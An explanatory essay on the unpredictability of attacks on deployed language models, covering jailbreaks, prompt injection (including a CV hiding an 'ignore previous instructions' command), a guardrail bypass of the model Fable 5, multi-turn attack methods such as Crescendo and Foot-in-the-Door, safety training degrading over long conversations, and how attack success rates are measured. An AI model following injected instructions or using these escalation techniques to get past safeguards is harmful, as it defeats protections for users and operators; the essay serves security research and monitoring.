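# Why attacks on deployed language models are hard to predict, and what that means for monitoring and incident forecasting

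## The claim that attacks on language models are hard to predict

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow the text it has received. Companies have used these models to build chatbots, coding assistants, and agents that read email or operate other software. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and before release they have testers look for ways to get past the refusals. The developers fix the weaknesses the testers find, but users find others after release. Many security researchers conclude that attacks on language models are hard to predict. If they are right, a developer cannot finish securing a model before release and has to keep monitoring it in use.

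Whether attacks on language models are hard to predict depends a good deal on what one is trying to predict. Knowing roughly what happens when somebody sends a model a message helps explain why.

### From a message to a reply

The model receives text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the model can refuse a question once and answer the same question another time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that that exact query produces a given unwanted behaviour.

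A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In a chatbot, the window holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation history and the newest message. A message and its reply make one turn. Many products also have a memory, which adds notes from earlier sessions to the window, and tools that let the model search the web, run code or send email. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count all of this as part of the system that needs securing, along with the monitoring and the human operators. They include all of this because text that does nothing in an isolated chatbot can do damage when the same model has permission to write to a database.

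Developers surround the model with guardrails, mechanisms meant to stop harmful input or output. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) describes five places to put them. A developer can restrict who can use the model and what they can enter, check a prompt before it reaches the model, train the model to refuse, check the reply before the user sees it, and limit what happens to the reply afterwards, for instance by first running generated code in an isolated environment. Many of these checks are AI systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller models that monitor interactions and block those that look dangerous. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so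 that fewer harmful ones get through.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do something its training or filters should make it refuse. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Call Me A Jerk*, where they tried to get GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, to insult them. It complied in 19% of conversations when they asked it directly to call them a jerk, and in 100% when they first asked it to call them a bozo. Sampling explains why the direct request sometimes worked but usually didn't, and adding one earlier turn to the conversation removed this uncertainty.

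In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. Prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap, since an injected instruction may itself be a jailbreak, but an injection can also have a different aim, such as getting an assistant to forward private files.

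The CV trick resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which somebody types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing the query so that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because they have no separate channels for commands and data and only predict the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise the real instructions or mark the untrusted text. Both help, but neither creates the hard boundary that the database has, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

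### Why a model vulnerability is not an ordinary bug

A vulnerability here is a property of a model, or of the application around it, that lets some input or sequence of inputs produce output or actions the developers meant to prevent. In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually in a specific part of the code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, observe that common software vulnerabilities come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to sanitize user input, and that programmers often fix them with small code changes. An international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number. The vendor issues a patch under that number, and customers can check whether they have installed it.

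A jailbroken model has no faulty line of code to correct, because it is still turning input into probabilities using billions of numbers fixed in training. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues on this basis that models should be kept out of the CVE catalogue, with a possible exception for models that someone has deliberately corrupted in training. Every model is open to jailbreaks, so assigning a CVE number to one of them would give customers no information about how to repair it. NVIDIA builds models itself and benefits from a position that leaves the repairs to whoever builds the application, but its point about the purpose of a CVE number seems sound.

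The contrast with conventional software is easy to overstate, though. The application around a model is ordinary software, and its bugs can include ones that allow prompt injection. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 numbered flaws of this type. The newest, from October 2026, affected the programming platform GitLab, which fixed it in specific releases like any other defect. Conventional computing also has weaknesses that patches can't eliminate. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking particular exploits and making the rest harder to carry out, which is the normal situation with language models.

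An episode from June 2026 shows how patching a jailbreak differs from patching ordinary software. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a technique that bypassed its guardrails and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone until 1 July. To address the problem, Anthropic added a classifier trained on the reported behaviour. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than before. By contrast, a programmer who fixes a SQL injection flaw expects the attack to stop working entirely and the website to run as it did before.

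*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, points out that a single flaw often affects models from several companies, which makes it hard even to decide whom to tell.

### The 2024 argument

All this makes it plausible that attacks will keep surprising developers. Momcilovic and colleagues, who work at the fortiss research institute in Munich and at IBM Research Europe, wrote a paper for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Most of it concerns assurance cases, which are structured arguments tying a claim of safety to its evidence. They also argue, from two premises, that incidents are to be expected whenever a language model is in use.

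One premise is that the vulnerabilities of language models are "virtually dynamic". The qualifier "virtually" is needed because a model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further, so a given input has the same chance of producing a given output today as it had last month. The paper acknowledges this but argues that nobody can map the weak spots in advance, so the operators' list of known weaknesses keeps growing, much as it would if the model were changing. It gives three reasons why the weak spots can't be mapped, some stronger than others.

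Logging everything a model does and analysing its internals takes a lot of computing and skilled labour. The results explain only a small part of the model's behaviour, because language models are so large and densely connected.

Most companies that deploy a model could not do this anyway, because they rent it from its developer and have only black-box access, meaning they send text in and get text back. A working group of security researchers made the same complaint at about the same time. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) noted that OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's architecture, training data or training method, so outsiders lacked the basic facts they needed to judge its security. Lack of access explains why a hospital or a bank that builds on somebody else's model struggles to predict attacks, but it can be only a minor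 part of the explanation, because developers struggle too. Anthropic has full access to Fable 5. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms attacked the guardrails for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and the Amazon technique still got through.

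The remaining reason, and the most important, is that nobody knows beforehand what share of possible attacks a set of guardrails covers. Inputs can be combined and ordered in too many ways, outputs are probabilistic, and the components that use those outputs differ between applications. If only a thousand different messages mattered and a conversation had five turns, there would be 1,000⁵, or a million billion, possible sequences of messages. A tester running a million of these conversations every second would need about 32 years to try each sequence once, and would have to try each more than once because the replies are random.

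The large number of possible conversations makes attacks on a language model hard to predict only if attackers also adapt. A tester can estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use by sampling real conversations at random, without trying them all. The estimate holds as long as future conversations resemble past ones. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the model's replies or defences, has a strong incentive to make them differ. This is why David C warns developers against filters that look for known malicious phrases, which an attacker can reword without limit.

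The other premise is that use changes the conditions in which a model operates, regardless of what anyone knows about them. People return to the same model, have long conversations with it, and use it for tasks its developers had not planned for. Companies add memory and connect new components, and each extension gives attackers more places to put their text. A model deep into a conversation, or doing an unfamiliar kind of work, may behave quite differently from the freshly started one that the testers examined.

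Momcilovic and colleagues limit their argument to models that receive no further training, because new training would require new evidence about the guardrails. Commercial systems seldom stay unchanged for that long. Fable 5, for example, got its new classifier within three weeks of its release. For such a product, one could make the claim without the qualifier "virtually".

### What follows from it

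The conclusion that incidents are to be expected is almost certainly true, but the paper's broad definition of an incident makes it much easier to reach than it looks. In ordinary usage, an incident involves harm or at least a near miss. Momcilovic and colleagues count any unintended output that reaches the user, regardless of the user's intent or the consequences, and their examples include hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. They define an attack just as broadly, as any input that may lead to such output. A companion paper, *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024), explicitly includes well-meaning users among the adversaries. Under these definitions, somebody who asks for a book recommendation and gets an invented title has carried out an attack and caused an incident.

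If a single unintended reply counts as an incident, the conclusion follows without either premise. Let *p* be the chance that a reply contains something unintended, and *n* the number of replies. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, this is about 63% after a million replies and more than 99.99% after ten million. For any *p* above zero, the chance approaches 100% as *n* grows, even if the model is perfectly transparent and its guardrails are fully mapped.

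There are good reasons for a paper of this kind to define "incident" so widely. A developer can observe an odd output, whereas any harm happens later and somewhere else. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024), another paper by the same group, advises engineers to keep monitoring and patching their defences after release, which is sensible even if most incidents are trivial. But a reader may mistake the conclusion for one about harm. The group treats serious incidents, as the AI Act defines them, separately, and says that an incident becomes serious only if somebody uses the output in a way that leads to the grave consequences listed in the Act. That generally does not happen if the user ignores the output or a later safeguard catches it. The argument contains no measurements, and it does not establish how often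 incidents become serious or show that serious harm is unpredictable.

It is also odd to cite this argument as evidence against prediction, because "Incidents can be expected" is itself a very safe prediction. According to the paper's introduction, predicting and preventing incidents is extremely difficult. Both statements can be true only because they are about different things.

### Three questions about prediction

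The claim that attacks on language models are hard to predict may be about any of three questions: whether a particular attack will work, whether any of many attempts will work (that is, how susceptible the model is), and how many harmful incidents will follow. People frequently confuse these questions, although an answer to one is often of little use for the others.

Whether a particular attack will work is a question about one input, or one conversation, against one system. Because of sampling, the best answer is usually a probability. Before the researchers ran the insult experiment, few forecasters would have predicted that the word "bozo" would raise the success rate from 19% to 100%. Afterward, anyone could predict the next attempt with the same model and the same words, giving the two-step version a near-certain chance of success and the plain request about a one-in-five chance. Forecasting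 an attack that somebody has already tried many times is therefore much easier than forecasting a new one, and claims of unpredictability mostly concern new attacks.

Susceptibility is how often a model fails against a stated set of attacks. It can be predictable even when the success of any single attack isn't. Suppose a tester has a hundred different attacks, each with an independent 2% chance of success. Nobody can say which will work, but the chance that at least one does is about 87%. Anthropic made this sort of forecast when it launched Fable 5, saying that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that it expected people to find some. People did so within days, but the forecast hadn't helped identify the technique.

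A larger study of persuasion shows the same pattern. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tried seven techniques of human persuasion, such as flattery and appeals to authority, on three newer models that reason before they answer. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised the rate at which the models went along with requests they should refuse from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a technique, but the size of the increase varied so much with the exact wording that the researchers warn against ranking the techniques. They also say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. Because they picked requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted, the 35.3% rate is not an estimate of how often these models misbehave in general. The study supports a forecast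 that social pressure will tend to make models of this kind more compliant, but it gives little basis for predicting what will happen in any one conversation.

The number of harmful incidents depends on many factors outside the model, including how many people attempt an attack, how persistent they are, how large the exposure is (the amount of use in which harm could occur), what the other guardrails catch, and whether the output lets an attacker do anything new. The parties to the Fable 5 affair disagreed about the last of these. Anthropic stated that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result, and it later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that outside cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that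 other leading models had the same issue. According to one official, however, two federal agencies judged the company's first round of changes inadequate and asked for more. Both sides agreed that the attack had worked, but they had no common measure of how much it mattered.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, a five-level scale from "informational" to "critical" that rates a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have rated as severe in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. The same output from the same model would score zero today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

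## How each turn of a conversation changes what the model may do next

A language model stores nothing between one turn and the next, so the surrounding software sends it the whole conversation again with each new message, and the reply depends on all of it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

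where *q*ₜ is the user's message at turn *t*, *r*ₜ is the reply, *M* is the model and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation history up to that point. Because of sampling, the reply is a random draw whose probabilities depend on both the message and the history. The software then adds *q*ₜ and *r*ₜ to the history, and the next reply depends on the longer version.

### Why the same message gets different answers

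Suppose a user writes "Can you give me the exact quantities?" The most probable reply is a list of weights if the conversation has been about bread, but a well-trained model will probably refuse if it has been about making a poison. A human expert would also take the earlier conversation into account, and a chatbot that ignored it would be useless.

The history also contains the model's own replies. If the user approaches the poison through a series of harmless chemistry questions and the model answers them all, the window then holds a long text in which an expert helpfully answers questions on this subject. Another helpful answer is now a more probable continuation than it was at the start. A refusal in the window makes a helpful answer less probable. Zhang and colleagues explain multi-turn attacks in much the same way. By the time the request becomes explicit, the model may already have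 accepted part of a harmless-looking framing or written material that makes a refusal less likely.

A filter that reads one message at a time has no access to *H*. It must treat the request for exact quantities the same way in both conversations, so it either blocks the baker or lets the poisoner through. An attacker can evade this filter by spreading a harmful aim over eight messages that an innocent user might each send.

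Developers can let the filter read the whole conversation, but this takes more computing and exposes the filter to the same enormous variety of inputs as the model. They can instead carry forward a short summary of the earlier context that matters for safety, which takes less computing. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for conversations in which signs of risk emerge gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses from the model GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in tests involving harm to others and by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm. These are OpenAI's own tests, but gains of that size suggest that missing context had caused a good share of the failures.

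### Why the number of conversations proves little

With 1,000 possible messages at each turn, as in the earlier five-turn example, a ten-turn conversation allows 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, sequences. A developer who runs a million ten-turn tests covers at most one sequence in 10²⁴. A billion tests would cover at most one in 10²¹.

These numbers don't prove that the model's behavior is impossible to predict. A pocket calculator that multiplies two fifteen-digit numbers also has close to 10³⁰ possible inputs, but anyone who knows arithmetic can predict the output for every one of them. A field contains infinitely many points, but a few thermometers are enough to estimate the temperature at all of them because temperature varies smoothly from place to place.

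Even with so many possible inputs, tests of a language model would generalise if similar conversations reliably led to similar behaviour, or if testers knew a rule connecting the conversation history to the reply. Momcilovic and colleagues' argument from the number of possible inputs therefore also depends on models lacking this kind of regularity. Researchers can test whether models lack it, and the most informative experiments so far involve no attacker.

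### Ordinary conversations also go wrong

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, arithmetic, summarising and similar tasks, and split each into pieces. They gave the model the whole instruction at once in the single-turn version, and used another language model to simulate a user who revealed it over several turns in the multi-turn version. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, the simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for his snowball fight, then supplied the facts one turn at a time.

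Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower in the multi-turn version. The rewording explains little of the drop, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model, so they could also compare a model's good runs with its bad ones. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model that solved a task in one conversation often failed it in another that contained the same facts.

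Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, because the software then nearly always picks the most probable token. With this setting, the gap for OpenAI's GPT-4o shrank to under 3 points in single-turn tests but stayed at around 30 points in conversations. A plausible reason is that a small difference in an early reply changes the history for every later reply.

The models often went wrong by answering too soon. They filled in missing facts with assumptions, offered a complete solution, and kept relying on it after the user contradicted it with new information. In a follow-up experiment, the simulated user ended the piecemeal conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o averaged about 91% on four tasks when a list like this opened the conversation, and about 77% when it came at the end. The list contained the same information in both cases, so the earlier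 turns alone can lower a model's score.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness to a smaller degree. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points in the multi-turn version, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, lost 22.4. Grok had the highest single-turn score but lost more points than Luna. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat also did worse in conversations than its single-turn results would suggest. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. That drop is harder to interpret because follow-up questions may be more difficult.

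### How smooth the behaviour is

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether similar conversations produce similar results. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than in the single-turn version. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", resent the user's remaining messages unchanged, and let the model write new replies.

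For tasks with a right or wrong answer, at least one such replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of the conversations. On average, though, 58% of individual replacements left the score unchanged, 32% improved it and 11% made it worse. Neither a reply's position in the conversation nor its distance from the final request helped much in predicting which replies mattered.

Some of the reversals were probably luck, because the model got another chance to answer. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements at temperature zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. They therefore compared edited replays with unedited ones on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. The edits still brought an average gain of about 8 points, so rerunning the conversation can't explain the whole effect.

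These results suggest that a model's behaviour is stable under many small changes to the conversation history but shifts abruptly under a few others. Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which changes will cause a shift. A developer estimating average quality can tolerate this, but it is a bigger problem in security because an attacker can search for the changes that do.

There is also no simple way to clean up the conversation history. When Li and colleagues replaced all of the model's earlier replies at once, they fixed 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail.

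Better training may help more. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to answer in conversations as they would if given all the information at once, which brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think the models have the ability but misread what the user wants. Much of the loss therefore looks fixable. But even a model that does well in conversations has to use the history, so an attacker can still exploit that history.

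### Safeguards in long conversations

All of these experiments measured whether models completed harmless tasks. They don't show that models also become less safe, but OpenAI has twice reported that this can happen. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes an August 2025 statement the company made amid a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, which said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. This can happen to a person in distress who isn't attacking the chatbot and may not realise that its behaviour has changed.

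The other report, from July 2026, concerned a model OpenAI had built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. One cause was that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one continuous run of the model). Training the model to remember its instructions made it follow them for longer. Neither statement came with a failure rate, so they show that safeguards can weaken over a long interaction, but not how often or how quickly.

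### State outside the chat

In many products, the reply can depend on stored memories, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other AI agents as well as the conversation history. Describing such a product requires replacing *H* in the formula with a larger state, *S*, that includes everything that can affect the next reply. Two people who type identical messages into new chats may get different behaviour because the product has stored different notes about them or a search has returned different pages.

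The parts of this state also affect one another. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) examines systems that look up documents before answering. Spreading a question over several turns changed which documents the system found, even though its meaning stayed the same. Retrieval improved the answers overall, but every retrieval method still did worse in the multi-turn version. Two methods with similar single-turn scores, 45.4 and 44.4, lost 6.0 and 3.7 points respectively.

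Agents can have an even larger state. In *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for studying groups of agents over long periods, each agent has tools and three persistent memory systems, and receives live news and weather. To repeat a run exactly, a tester would also have to restore every agent's memories and the news and weather from that run.

State can also carry over between separate chats. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents over a long series of separate sessions, with only the documents passing from one session to the next. Each edit was paired with another that should undo it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merge the files back together. After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted or lost an average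 of 25% of the content.

Scores after two edits were a poor guide to scores after twenty. GPT 5 fell from 91.5 to 48.3, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1 to 64.1. The average scores declined smoothly, but around 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points. A forecaster could extend the average curve with some confidence but could not tell which edit would ruin the ledger. Newer models make these errors less often. OpenAI's scores on the test rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

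### What a deployer can reset or log

A company that deploys a model can start a new chat, delete stored memories and restore a database from a backup. It can also drop the oldest part of a long conversation, although this may help only a little. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of website programming through conversation, cutting the context limit from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 42.0 to 47.8, still below the single-turn score of 76.1.

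The company cannot reset other parts of the state. It cannot recall an email that an agent has sent, change somebody else's web page, or erase the memory of another firm's agent. Resetting the chat removes the earlier attempts from the model's context, but the attacker still knows which wording worked and can use it in the new chat.

Logging has similar limits. The company can record every message, reply and tool call, and if it also saves the retrieved documents, it can reconstruct most of what the model received. It usually cannot record the internal computation of a model it rents. It may also be unable to keep the text for privacy reasons. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, lists an OpenAI article from August 2026 on offering "zero data retention" for its frontier models. Under such an arrangement, the provider does not store a customer's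 inputs and outputs. If the customer keeps no copy either, nobody can recover the history that led to a failure.

### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

The experiments so far offer no general rule connecting a conversation's history to the model's next reply. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to one with a mathematical argument. Its theorem needs stronger assumptions than the common summary, which is that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives a probability above zero.

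Wolf and colleagues start by giving every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P*₋ is a component that tends to produce badly scoring text, *P*₊ is one that tends to produce well scoring text, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. In a well-trained model, α is tiny. A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence:

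odds of *P*₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × *P*₋(prompt)/*P*₊(prompt)

Text that is much more typical of the bad component than of the good one therefore raises the bad component's weight. The key assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence drawn from *P*₋ raises the logarithm of the ratio on the right by more than a fixed amount β on average, however long the prompt already is.

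Suppose that α is one in a million and β is 2. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about e², or 7.4. After seven sentences the odds are roughly even, and after ten they are almost 500 to 1 in favour of the bad component. Making α a thousand times smaller would add only three or four sentences. This is why Wolf and colleagues conclude that training a model to misbehave very rarely is not enough to protect it from an attacker. Their Theorem 1 states that a prompt of

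(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences can push the expected score of the next sentence below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative score that the bad component never exceeds on average, whatever the prompt, and ε is as small a margin as one likes.

In a conversation, the model's own replies also affect the weights. A refusal is typical of *P*₊, so it shifts the weights back towards good behaviour, and the user has to write more text to overcome it. The longer the model's replies, the more text the user needs. On this account, an early refusal makes the model harder to attack later in the conversation. By the same reasoning, an attacker benefits from opening questions that draw out cooperative replies, as in the attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe.

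Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model Meta released in 2023. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to misbehave and used its output as prompts for the original. For a behaviour they call agreeableness, the original began to misbehave after around three sentences, close to what the theory predicted from their estimates of α and β. This gives the theory some support, but the fine-tuned copy may differ from any bad component the original contains, and disagreeable remarks are very different from instructions for a serious crime.

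The theorem's assumptions are also hard to check. Almost any language model gives almost any string of text a probability above zero, but the theorem also requires a component that stays distinguishable at every length and behaves badly after every possible prompt. That requirement is much stronger, and the experiment doesn't show that real models contain such a component for every dangerous behaviour. *Emergence World* is one of the works that restate the theorem without this requirement.

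Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the next sentence, and one bad sentence is rarely a usable harmful answer. The theorem also applies only to a model on its own. In deployment, a separate classifier can stop the reply, the context window may be too short for the prompt, and the company can close the attacker's account.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) later extended the argument to filters in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that training which only makes harmful outputs less likely leaves them possible, and that filters with limited computing power may not catch them all. In their tests, the measured rate of harmful output levelled off above zero as they strengthened the filters. However, they identified harm by looking for keywords, so some of the remaining outputs they counted as harmful may have been harmless.

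*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that an attacker can write prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof requires the model to share a secret key with the attacker, so it is a reason for concern about models that might cooperate with attackers, but weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

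In Wolf and colleagues' theory, the bound on the model's expected behaviour falls along an S-shaped curve as the prompt gets longer, and anyone who knew α and β could calculate roughly where the drop would come. For the prompts they studied, this comes closer to showing that attacks are predictable, although the result is sometimes taken to show the opposite. Real attackers can use any other kind of prompt, and the theorem gives no such curve for those.

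## What experiments on multi-turn attacks have measured

Theory doesn't provide a success curve for real attacks, so researchers have to run the attacks and count how many succeed. Many of their experiments measure how much an attacker gains by spreading a request over several turns instead of putting it in one message. Single-turn tests cost much less, but a developer who runs only those is assuming that the results also apply to multi-turn conversations.

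In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced human attackers try to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). The team worked mainly at Scale AI, which tests models commercially. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per goal, and up to three people could try the same goal. Depending on the defence, the attackers succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of 240 harmful goals. Three of the defences were also tested against six automated single-turn attacks, and the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six combined. Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, which other researchers have since reused.

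The models tested are now outdated, and even in 2024 the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of multiple turns, because it compared people holding conversations with programs sending single messages. It also limited the people by time and the programs by computing steps. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these goals took more than one turn, but nobody had asked the attackers to try to succeed in one. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

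### Search budget and judge

Later attack methods automated the conversation, and their designers reported high success rates. Each designer usually chose the number of attempts and the judge, however, which makes the rates hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to run such methods under common conditions. They took five of them and gave each the same 159 harmful goals:

- Crescendo starts on a harmless topic and moves gradually towards the harmful one.
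- Foot-in-the-Door gets the model to agree to small requests and then to larger ones.
- Chain of Attack plans a series of increasingly relevant questions and backtracks when one fails.
- ActorBreaker approaches the goal through people connected with it, and can switch from one to another.
- XTeaming has several AI agents plan the conversation, and can start again with a new plan.

An attacker's search budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts allowed. In the generous setting, each method ran as its designers had configured it, with up to 50 messages to the target. In the limited setting, every method got at most ten messages and three retries per turn, and none could restart. Zhang and colleagues also scored the generous runs twice, once with each method's own judge and once counting a success only if three judges agreed. The success rates against GPT-5, in percent, were:

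| Method | Own budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

A developer going by the first column would worry most about Chain of Attack and least about Crescendo. When the attacks are tested under the same conditions, Crescendo ranks second and Foot-in-the-Door drops from second to last. XTeaming's success rate fell by almost half with the smaller budget, probably because it relies on restarting with fresh plans. The smaller budget did not reduce the success rate of Crescendo, which does not need restarts.

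The judge mattered even more for some methods. Against GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, although the model's replies were the same. Multi-turn attacks are particularly hard to score because a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful information earlier, or may answer only part of it, and judges can disagree about whether such an attack succeeded.

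Requiring three judges to agree is a stricter standard, but it can reject real successes along with false ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the purpose caught 97.4% of the replies that people considered harmful, while three general-purpose chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If half of the replies were harmful, the classifier would report a success rate of about 58%, because it also flags some harmless replies, and the worst chat model would report 3% or 4%. The true success rate for Foot-in-the-Door therefore probably lies somewhere between 17.6% and 86.8%.

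Allowing many attempts also makes a judge's errors more damaging. Evaluators commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts, so each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 18% of goals after ten attempts and on 64% after fifty. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a method that makes many attempts had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

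### What a published rate predicts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate of something only once researchers have specified which harmful goals it covers, what counts as success and what the attacker may do. Two rates that differ in any of these may estimate different things. They liken careless use of success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix.

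A published rate therefore roughly predicts what an attacker with the same method and budget would achieve against the same version of the model, as scored by the same judge. Changing one of these can cut the rate by half or more, as the MT-JailBench results show. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and chose not to calculate a pooled effect because the studies' attackers, judges and benchmarks differed too much.

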